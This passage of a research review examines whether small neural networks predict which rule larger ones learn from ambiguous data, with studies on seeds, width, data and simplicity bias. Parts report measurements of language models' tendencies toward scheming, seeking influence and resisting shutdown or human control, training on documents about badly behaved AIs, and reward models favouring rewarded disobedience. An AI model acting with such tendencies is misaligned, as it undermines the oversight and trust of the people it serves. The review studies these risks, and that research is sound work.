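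An average score would hide this change. An average of 70 percent could mean that every network gets 70 percent of conflict inputs right, or that 70 percent of networks get all of them right. These cases are very different for safety, because a laboratory usually deploys one large model. Someone who had studied only three-layer networks might have correctly guessed that a six-layer network would usually favour the hierarchical rule. But they would have expected it to make occasional mistakes, and some six-layer networks got every conflict input wrong.

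This experiment varied depth, so the limit theorem for width does not apply. All the networks had 512-dimensional embeddings and used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, and the paper reports no muP scaling. Part of the difference between depths could therefore be because this learning rate suited one depth better than another.

Zhao and colleagues also found two peaks in the loss on conflict inputs, which varies continuously, so the two clusters are not a side effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. In a related experiment, they made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model, randomized the final attention layer and output layer separately in each, and trained the copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. The training loss formed one smooth peak across the 80 runs, but the loss on the exam formed separate clusters because some copies had relearned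 how to answer in the multiple-choice format and others had not.

### Counting brackets or checking their order

The same thing happens in a much simpler task. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Under the "equal-count" rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The "nested" rule also requires each closing bracket to have an opening partner before it. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The conflict inputs were strings like "())(", which satisfy the equal-count rule but break the nested rule.

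All 270 networks used the same learning rate and reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings like those in training. On conflict inputs, 66 followed the equal-count rule every time, and 28 gave the nested answer at least 90 percent of the time. The rest were less consistent or did something else. Sixty-one of those 66 equal-count networks had one layer, five had three, and none had two.

Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed a third rule on conflict inputs, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. This rule doesn't fit the training data, because it accepts about half of the invalid strings. The networks did not use it on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on strings like those in the training data. An experimenter who tests only for rules that fit the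 data could miss such behaviour.

Weight decay influenced which rule the networks learned, but its effect depended on depth. It pushed two-layer networks towards the nested rule, and one-layer and three-layer networks towards equal-count. A weight decay chosen to favour the nested rule in a two-layer network could therefore have the opposite effect in a three-layer one. The random choice of initial weights and data order also mattered, about equally. With all other settings fixed, changing either one could shift accuracy on conflict inputs by more than 90 percentage points.

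Li and colleagues also report that width made no significant difference, but by width they mean the number of attention heads. They kept the hidden size at 64, so networks with more heads had no more units or parameters. They therefore did not test the effect of width in the sense that muP uses.

A network's internal activity on ordinary strings often revealed which rule it had learned, even though its accuracy on those strings did not. Some attention heads, the components that select which earlier symbols to use, distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96 percent favoured the nested rule on conflict inputs, but checking for these heads missed about a third of the networks that favoured that rule. When the team disabled the attention patterns, some networks followed the nested rule less, as expected, but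 others followed it more. The heads were therefore a useful sign of the rule, but not always part of what produced it. To apply this to a large model, a laboratory would first have to learn from small models what the heads indicate, and then assume that they indicate the same thing in the large one.

### Equal losses at different sizes

In an earlier study, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained language models of different sizes on artificial text with known statistics, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Once a model was close to this minimum, making it larger could hardly improve the loss. They then froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations to recover some property of the text. On three kinds of artificial text, the larger models did better by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points at almost the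 same loss.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the implicit bias of the training algorithm, meaning its tendency to pick some solutions over others with the same loss. A large network could in principle reproduce a small one exactly, for example by setting its extra weights to zero, and would then have the same representations, but training did not lead to that solution. The training method also mattered. The team trained one transformer with 235 million parameters normally and another with an extra objective designed to spoil its representations. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206, but on one task the classifier was right 49.2 percent of the time with the first network and 42.3 percent with the second.

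Their explanation is that after the loss reaches its minimum, the noise in gradient descent keeps moving the weights towards flatter regions, where the loss curves less. Larger networks contain flatter solutions. In one series, the total curvature, summed over every direction, fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as networks grew, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 percent. Total curvature can fall even when sharpness stays the same.

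The study shows that a small and a large language model with equal losses can start fine-tuning with different features available. If the fine-tuning data are ambiguous, the rule each model learns could depend on which feature is easier for it to use. The study doesn't show that size changed which rule a network followed, because it had no conflict inputs and networks this close to the minimum make nearly the same predictions on ordinary text.

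### How chance decides a near-tie

A toy model makes it easier to see how the split between seeds could depend on width. Suppose that training slightly favours the intended rule, by an amount δ, which we can call the lean. The seed adds noise, which shrinks as the network widens. The intended rule's lead in a given run is

lead = δ + z/√n,

where n is the width and z is a random number from a standard normal distribution, drawn afresh for each seed. The run follows the intended rule if the lead is positive and the proxy if it is negative. The noise shrinks like 1/√n because that is how much the outputs of muP networks should vary around their limit. The share of runs that follow the proxy is then Φ(−δ√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

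With δ = 0.01, networks follow the proxy rule in about 44 percent of runs at width 256, 26 percent at 4,096 and 0.5 percent at 65,536. Very wide networks therefore nearly always follow the intended rule, but two laboratories that each trained one network at width 256 would often reach opposite conclusions.

With about 480 small runs, experimenters would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the lean by telling a 44 percent share from an even split. If they record the size of each run's lead as well as the winner, about 310 runs are enough, and the average lead across those runs would have the right sign more than 99 percent of the time. By the compute estimate in the test design above, 310 runs at width 256 use only slightly more compute than one run at width 4,096, and that one large run would follow the proxy 26 percent of the time. The small runs are therefore the better way to find the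 lean, provided it is the same at both widths.

The noise doesn't always fade with width. Under standard scaling, a network's output before training is random, and its size barely changes with width. *Tensor Programs*-style limits for such networks still depend on this random start, and *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* found that this randomness prevents networks with different seeds from converging to the same outputs. If the noise in the toy model stayed at its width-256 level, the model would learn the proxy in 44 percent of runs at every width.

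Changing the data order can have a similar effect, because the limit for muP networks depends on that order. Suppose each data order shifts the lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02, whatever the width. Even infinitely wide networks would then follow the proxy in about 31 percent of runs. Qin and colleagues changed the data order along with the initial weights, so networks trained with different seeds could still learn different rules at any width without contradicting the limit theorem.

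### When the lean changes with width

So far, width has affected only the noise in the toy model. But Vyas and colleagues found that the differences between narrow and wide networks were mostly systematic. To add a systematic difference to the model, let the lean be δ(n) = 0.01 − 5/n. The lean is still close to 0.01 in very wide networks, but negative below a width of 500.

| Width | Proxy share if the lean is always 0.01 | Proxy share if the lean is 0.01 − 5/n |
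|---|---|---|
| 256 | 44% | 56% |
| 1,024 | 37% | 43% |
| 4,096 | 26% | 29% |
| 65,536 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

At width 256, most runs now follow the proxy, although nearly all very wide networks follow the intended rule. Training more networks at width 256 makes the experimenters more confident in the wrong answer. With 310 runs, the average lead would have the wrong sign more than 99 percent of the time.

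Runs at a few other widths would reveal the problem. The average lead would be about −0.0095 at width 256, almost zero at 512 and +0.0051 at 1,024, and with 310 seeds at each width, the rise would be clearly distinguishable from noise. The problem would be harder to notice if the lean changed sign only at a width of 50,000.

Something like this happens when real networks learn to count. Zhao and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to write out consecutive numbers, using sequences of up to 30, and tested them on sequences of 60. A network can fit the training data without learning a method that works for longer sequences. As width increased from 64 to 1,024, the average score on long sequences fell and then rose, because the share of runs that succeeded fell and then recovered. Among the successful runs, scores kept improving with width.

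With 250 seeds at each size, the dip is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who had tested only the narrower networks would have wrongly expected the widest ones to succeed less often. But the learning rate was 0.001 at every width, and under standard scaling the best learning rate changes with width, so we can't tell from this experiment whether muP networks would show the same dip.

### How training can magnify small differences

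The noise in the toy model comes from the initial weights, and training can amplify such differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers from the same initial weights, on the same data in the same order, but slightly altered one network in each pair. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to lead the two networks to different solutions. The loss rose along the straight line between their final weights, which suggests that they had settled in separate valleys of the loss. Reordering the units to match them up did not remove the rise.

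The sensitive period was very short, and the same small changes had much less effect when the team made them 0.5 percent of the way through training. A wider, shallower network with a similar number of parameters was more stable, and a longer learning-rate warmup helped further, but neither removed the early sensitivity. The distance between the networks did not grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues did not test conflict inputs, and two networks in separate valleys could still follow the same rule.

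The effect of magnification on which rule a model learns depends on what is magnified. Suppose two rules each grow at a rate proportional to the square of their own current strength, until their strengths add up to 1 and the model fits the data. If they start at 0.011 and 0.010, they end at about 0.90 and 0.10, so a 10 percent head start becomes a nine-to-one lead. Magnifying a head start this way could explain why runs fall into separate clusters, but it doesn't change which rule wins, because the rule that starts ahead stays ahead.

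A different rule can win if training magnifies the noise more than the lean. This could happen if the evidence for the intended rule comes from examples that the network learns late, after a random early advantage has already grown. In the toy model, if the noise grows tenfold while the lean stays at 0.01, the proxy wins 40 percent of runs at width 65,536 instead of 0.5 percent. Getting back to 0.5 percent would take a network 100 times as wide, or about 6.6 million units per layer, because the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. If the noise doubled every 1,000 steps, each additional 1,000 steps would require a network four times as wide to keep the same rate.

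Standard proofs that finite networks stay close to their infinite-width limit allow the gap to grow exponentially with training time, so they guarantee little about long runs, according to Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*. They prove a much better bound for some networks with one hidden layer, using a scaling that matches muP in this case. Under their conditions, the width needed to stay close to the limit grows only as a power of the training time and the number of inputs.

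Small errors can grow large in this setting because some units start near a saddle, where the loss is almost flat and a unit hardly moves at first. A slight push affects when a unit escapes, and units that escape at different times can end up far apart. But if the saddle is flat enough, the total magnification is limited. In one example, a unit's alignment with the target direction, α, grows at a rate of about α³. A small error in α grows in proportion to that rate, so it becomes up to 1,000 times larger as α goes from 0.1 to 1, and then stops growing. If the rate were proportional to α itself, a unit that started extremely close to the saddle could magnify errors exponentially for a long time.

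The guaranteed widths are still far too large to be practical. For this example, the theorem requires a width of at least the number of inputs raised to the power 52, which is 10 to the power 104 for 100 inputs. In simulations, however, Glasgow and colleagues looked for tasks on which finite networks would fail to follow the limit, including some that broke the theorem's conditions, and found none. Once the networks were wide enough, the squared gap between their outputs and the limit's shrank at least as fast as one over the width. They still expect failures if a sizeable fraction of the units is drawn extremely close to a saddle. They measured the gap on ordinary inputs, so the simulations don't show how wide a network must be for its answers on conflict inputs to settle.

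### What a defender of the limit can still claim

None of these studies refutes the claim that sufficiently wide muP networks differing only in width and initial weights agree on a conflict input, except when two answers are nearly tied. The question-formation experiments changed depth or data, the bracket experiments kept the hidden size fixed, and the counting experiments changed width without adjusting the learning rate.

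The defender can also argue that muP is the right setting to look for this agreement. Under standard scaling, unlike under muP, the weights of narrow and wide networks start far apart at any depth, and numerical checks in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* suggest that training doesn't usually bring them together. Chance may therefore matter less in muP networks than the split between seeds in ordinary networks of the same size would suggest.

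Some evidence suggests that chance matters less in larger models. Zhao and colleagues repeated the exam experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a data mixture on which only some copies of the smaller model had relearned the answer format, and the larger model relearned it consistently. But this experiment tested whether a model could learn a skill. A more capable model might succeed every time and still vary just as much in which of two equally learnable rules it learns. Li and colleagues likewise expect larger scale to reduce random variation but not eliminate it.

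The defender's most useful claim is that small networks can learn different rules from one another and still be used to predict which rule very wide networks will follow, if one rule's average lead over the other has the same sign at small and large widths. Prediction may therefore still be possible when networks of width 256 split evenly between the rules. But the defender has to give up the claim that a matching loss shows the small network is wide enough, because the loss can match at every width while the average lead changes sign. Measuring the lead at several widths is better evidence, but it can't rule out a change of sign beyond the widest network tested.

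## How preferences between rules have changed with model size and data

Researchers can use a small model's preference between rules to predict a larger model's only if that preference persists with the extra depth, data and training time that usually come with greater width. There is good evidence that small and large language models respond similarly to a change in their training data. But the rule a network prefers can change as its training data grows, even if the network stays the same size.

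### How small and large models respond to different data

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten bodies of text. Six were existing collections, such as Wikipedia, books or scientific papers. The other four came from methods for selecting useful text, one of which the team ran in reverse to pick the most harmful examples. They measured each model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the text that was best for small models was also best for a model with 760 million parameters.

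On four of the six test sets, the losses of small and large models correlated strongly across the ten bodies of text, even for the smallest models, which had about 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute. The correlation was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two tests of question answering. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with the large model's. Agreement on single test examples was less consistent, being high for most HellaSwag examples but often weak for SQuAD.

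These models differed in depth and training data as well as width. The smallest had 384 units per layer, 10 layers and 0.84 billion tokens of training text, while the largest had 1,536 units per layer, 24 layers and more than 15 billion tokens. The team lists the same learning rate for models of 125, 350 and 760 million parameters and doesn't mention muP for language models. The agreement therefore held without careful scaling of the learning rate.

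However, small and large models can behave differently despite a strong correlation. Suppose a laboratory trains small and large CoinRun agents on three sets of levels, with these invented results.

| Training levels with the coin moved | Small agents that run past the coin | Large agents that run past the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% |
| 2% | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 30% | 20% |

The share of large agents that follow the proxy here is always two thirds of the share of small agents that do, so the two are perfectly correlated. But when the coin is moved in 2 percent of the levels, most small agents follow the proxy and most large ones don't. Results like those of Khaddaj and colleagues are therefore better evidence about which changes to the data will help a large model than about which rule it will follow. If moving some coins helps small agents, it will probably help large ones too.

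### Pretraining data and the preference for grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the choice between rules directly in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They gave language models 20 ambiguous tasks, each of which paired a grammatical rule with a superficial one. In one task, the models had to sort sentences into two classes. Every training sentence in the first class had both a main verb ending in "-ing" and the word "the", and none in the second class had either. The researchers then tested the models on sentences with only one of the two features.

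In one study, researchers pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, with three versions for each amount of text. They also tested the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion words. Most of the models could learn the grammatical rules when no other rule fitted the data. But when a superficial rule fitted equally well, the models trained on up to 1 billion words generally chose it. Only the public version often chose the grammatical rule, and it still chose the superficial one much of the time.

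Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the training sentences with exceptions that fitted only the grammatical rule. Models with more pretraining needed fewer exceptions to adopt that rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of exceptions at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
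| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partway through the switch with no exceptions |

Someone who had tested only models trained on less text would have found a clear preference for superficial rules and might have wrongly expected it to last. Checking whether the models could learn grammar would not have shown that the preference would change, since most of them learned grammar long before they preferred it. The preference also depended on the pair of rules, so a result for one pair may be a poor guide to another. Most models chose grammar over sentence length even when the training examples included no exceptions, but they strongly favoured a rule based on capital letters over grammar.

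The amount of text probably caused most of the change, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. For each amount, the team trained 10 or 25 models with randomly chosen settings, including model size, and kept three good ones of equal size, so models trained on more text could also be larger. All twelve models had the same peak learning rate, whatever their size. Another team trained the public version, partly on text from other sources.

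### The cost of a rule and the cost of its mistakes

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an explanation for why more data can change the preferred rule. They treat learning as a problem of sending a message. Suppose two people have the same set of images, but only one of them knows the labels and wants to send them in as few bits as possible. The sender can describe a rule for guessing the labels and then correct its mistakes. The total cost in bits is

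L + N·h,

where L is the length of the rule's description, N is the number of training examples, and h is the average number of bits per example needed to correct the rule's guesses. The sender pays L only once but pays h for every example. A short but unreliable rule is therefore cheapest for a small dataset, and a longer, more accurate rule becomes cheapest as the dataset grows.

One of their experiments used coloured pictures of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell whether the digit was at least 5. The shape always gave the right answer, while the colour gave it 75 percent of the time. Correcting the errors of a rule that is right 75 percent of the time takes about 0.81 bits per example. Suppose, using invented lengths, that describing the colour rule takes 200 bits and describing the shape rule takes 2,000. The total number of bits for each rule would be as follows.

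| Training examples | Cost with the colour rule | Cost with the shape rule | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 606 bits | 2,000 bits | Colour |
| 1,000 | 1,011 bits | 2,000 bits | Colour |
| 2,000 | 1,823 bits | 2,000 bits | Colour |
| 5,000 | 4,256 bits | 2,000 bits | Shape |

The switch comes at about 2,200 examples, where correcting the colour rule's errors takes as many bits as the 1,800 saved by its shorter description. If colour were right 95 percent of the time, the switch would come at about 6,300 examples, and if it failed only once in 10,000 examples, at about 1.2 million. If colour were always right, the switch would never come, because neither rule would need corrections and the colour rule would still have the shorter description. The original CoinRun levels are like this last case. By this account, training on more of them would not make an agent prefer the coin if "go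 to the right" is the simpler rule.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea on networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained until they stopped improving on datasets of different sizes. They kept the network and learning rate fixed and varied how reliable and how complex the features were. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched between features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. The networks changed gradually, though, and relied on both features around the switch.

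The prediction partly depends on the networks themselves. To estimate the description length of a rule, the team trained the same kind of network on data where only that rule worked, and added up its extra loss before it had learned the rule. A "simple" rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The theory shows that how easily networks learn each rule separately predicts which one they prefer when both are available, but it doesn't explain why one is easier to learn.

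This definition also suggests how width could affect the choice. Suppose a wider network learned shapes from fewer examples, so that the shape rule took only 1,200 bits. It would switch to that rule at about 1,200 examples instead of 2,200. With 1,500 examples, the narrow network would use the colour rule and the wide one the shape rule. Marty and colleagues didn't vary width, so it is unknown whether description lengths change in this way.

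More data can also lead a network away from the intended rule. In a second experiment, the team flipped 15 percent of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85 percent of the time. They coloured the digits according to one of two opposite schemes, which made colour useless on its own. However, a strip of pixels at the edge of each picture revealed the scheme, so a network that memorized the 100 possible strips could use them with colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data and on the strips when they had more. Similarly, if people make predictable mistakes when labelling data, a model with enough examples could lower its loss by learning those mistakes.

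Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex rules, because the network has already learned part of what they require. This fits the RoBERTa results. Exceptions lengthen the description of a superficial rule, so a model should need fewer of them to prefer the grammatical rule once pretraining has shortened that rule's description. But nobody measured description lengths in those models.

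### Larger models and unintended preferences

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. For each of 69 pairs of instruction types, they fine-tuned a model on one type and tested it on the other. Some tests changed only the topic or difficulty, for example from programming to American history. Others separated following instructions from habits that usually go along with it. In one of these, the prompt told the responder not to do something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it. A 30-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response.

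Smaller models' test accuracies predicted fairly well where the large model would do well or badly. Across the 69 pairs, the correlation with the large model's accuracy was 0.74 for a model with 3 billion parameters, 0.90 for 7 billion and 0.95 for 13 billion. The 3-billion model came from a separate project, OpenLLaMA, so its lower correlation may partly reflect different pretraining. Because the team used existing models, they could not separate the effects of width and depth or control how learning rates changed with size.

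Clymer and colleagues found that larger models handled new topics and harder problems better, but were no more accurate on average on the tests for unintended preferences. The 30-billion-parameter model picked the response that was more probable as ordinary text on 70 percent of test examples, but picked the correct response on only 66 percent. As models grew, their mistakes overlapped more with those that would result from always picking the more probable response. This is evidence against Koch and colleagues' hope that larger models would misgeneralize less, at least for reward models within a tenfold range of sizes.

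In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of compute and controlled training better. They trained 255 language models on three datasets, using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model. Widths ranged from 512 to 4,096, and depth increased with width. For each compute budget, they tried different combinations of model size and amount of training text. The learning rate was inversely proportional to width, in line with muP, and increased with batch size.

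They tracked the ratio between a model's losses on two kinds of text. If each loss follows a power law, so does the ratio, and the order of the two losses can reverse while both keep falling. Suppose the loss on one dialect of English starts 5 percent higher than on another, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers the ratio by 2.3 percent. After a hundredfold increase, the two losses are almost equal. After a thousandfold increase, the first dialect's loss is 2 percent lower. In one of the three datasets, the smallest models did slightly worse on Singaporean English than on Nigerian English, but the order reversed at about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

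Held and colleagues also separated the effects of model size and data. When they made models larger but kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps in loss between dialects shifted about as much as when they increased both. Giving a 40-million-parameter model more text hardly changed the gaps. More data did shift the preferred rule in the RoBERTa and coloured-digit experiments, but the results don't contradict each other, because a gap in loss between dialects is not a choice between two rules that fit the same training data.

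The team also applied the method to risky tendencies, using multiple-choice questions that Anthropic had generated with a language model. They measured the probability a model gave to answers that expressed tendencies such as a desire for influence or resistance to being shut down. Answers about self-improvement, influence and self-replication became more likely as compute grew. The probability of answers that expressed scheming hardly changed, with slopes between −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. For answers that expressed resistance to human control, the probability stayed flat or fell, by at most 0.39 points.

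These trends are weak evidence about what larger models will do. Held and colleagues tested models that had been pretrained only to predict text, and measured agreement with a statement, not behaviour. The largest models they tested used only slightly more compute than the 760-million-parameter model in the study by Khaddaj and colleagues. Models this small could show a flat trend because they lack the abilities that scheming requires.

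### An intervention that faded in a larger model

Tice and colleagues (2026) tried to influence language models' later preferences by training some on invented documents about AIs that behaved well and others on invented documents about AIs that behaved badly. On multiple-choice questions about similar situations, the first group gave the aligned answer about 75 percent of the time and the second group about 60 percent.

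In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers repeated the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and skipped this step for a third. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller and all the scores were much higher. In ordinary conversations, the two sets of documents had similar effects on most tests. Both generally left the model at least as well aligned as the copy trained without them, and on one benchmark, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did best. On tests where the models acted as agents, the three models'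 average scores did not differ significantly. More reinforcement learning affected alignment more than the choice of documents did.

The experiment gives a reason not to assume that an intervention will carry over, but it doesn't show that model size made the effect fade. The later training and many of the tests also differed from the original study, and the effect weakened as the tests became less like the documents. A smaller model might have shown the same pattern if OpenAI had trained and tested it the same way. Each condition also had only one model, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

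### How far a fitted curve can reach

Even if a preference changes smoothly with model size, researchers still have to estimate the curve from a limited number of small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied this problem for language model loss. They fitted a curve to the losses of models with 4 to 34 million parameters, with larger models trained on more text, and used it to predict the loss of a model with 268 million parameters.

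The prediction worked only after a thorough search for good hyperparameter settings. Trying 4 or 16 random settings per size produced no usable curve. With 64, the curve was clearly visible but predicted poorly, and with 256 it predicted accurately. Small models needed this much tuning because good settings were rarer for them. About 8 percent of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues searched separately at each size and did not use muP. Poorly tuned small models could also distort a study of rule preferences.

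They judge models by loss because earlier work found that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. That finding holds for scores on ordinary benchmarks but not for rule preferences, as the question-formation networks showed. Lourie and colleagues also warn that the link between loss and capability stops holding when the data change.

Extrapolation became unreliable further from the fitted sizes. Several independent fits, each from 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes, agreed near the data but spread apart at larger sizes because they gave very different estimates of the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model. This affected a comparison between two transformer designs. The fitted curves predicted that one would eventually overtake the other if each design had its own limiting loss, but not if both had the same limit.

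Rule preferences could be even harder to extrapolate, because the sign of the limit determines which rule is preferred. In the imitation test described earlier, the average margin is positive if networks favour the proxy. The table compares two invented curves for this margin, both of the form μ_∞ + Cn^(−β).

| Width n | 0.1 + 0.9 × (128/n)^0.5 | −0.5 + 1.5 × (128/n)^0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
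| 256 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 512 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 1,024 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 4,096 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 65,536 | 0.14 | −0.16 |

Up to width 1,024, the curves never differ by more than about 0.03. If the margin varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 networks would be uncertain by about as much, so the experimenters couldn't tell which curve was right. Both curves predict that networks of width 4,096 will mostly follow the proxy, but their predictions differ at width 65,536. Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely separated sizes over many similar ones. Here, moving some of the widths closer to 4,096 would help distinguish the curves more than adding a few seeds at width 128.

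### The missing test under muP

We found no experiment that measures preferences between rules across widths under muP on ambiguous data, though a longer search might find one. Each study in this section lacks part of what such a test needs.

| Study | What changed | Learning rate across sizes | Did it test a choice between rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues, language models | Width, depth and data | Same rate at three sizes | No |
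| Khaddaj and colleagues, image classifiers | Width | Scaled by muP | No |
| Warstadt and colleagues | Pretraining data, possibly model size | Same peak rate | Yes |
| Marty and colleagues | Data | One size, one rate | Yes |
| Clymer and colleagues | Model size | Not controlled | In some tests |
| Held and colleagues | Width, depth and data | Scaled in line with muP | No |
| OpenAI | Model size, later training and tests | No scaling rule given | In some tests |
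| Lourie and colleagues | Model size and data | Searched at each size | No |

The image classifiers in the second row come closest. Khaddaj and colleagues trained ResNets under muP on CIFAR-10, at a quarter of the standard width and at twice it. They chose four test photographs and retrained the networks many times with different training images removed, including up to three quarters of the images from the test photograph's class. For each photograph, they recorded the margin by which the networks favoured the right answer, averaged over eight networks. The margins of the narrow and wide networks rose and fell together in a nearly linear relationship.

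In a related experiment on ImageNet, the team used small networks to estimate how much each training image affected a large network's outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, estimates from the large network itself scored 0.21, and estimates from a network about 1,000 times smaller scored 0.19. Width therefore had little effect on their quality, although both scores are low. If the same holds for ambiguous data, a laboratory could use narrow networks to find the training examples that push a wide network towards a proxy. But neither experiment had conflict inputs, and averaging over eight networks would hide a split between seeds.

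*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes an ambiguous task that would suit these networks. Each training image is a collage of a handwritten digit and a CIFAR photograph, and either part alone predicts the label. In the test images, only one part predicts the label and the other is random. Networks with the standard nonlinear function, ReLU, relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. The team could shift the preference towards either part by changing only the nonlinear function.

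Experimenters could train networks on these collages at several widths under muP and count how many follow each part. Standard ReLU networks might not reveal much, because their preference for the digit could weaken by half as they widen and every network would still follow the digit. An effect of width would be much easier to see with an activation function that gives networks almost no preference between the two parts.
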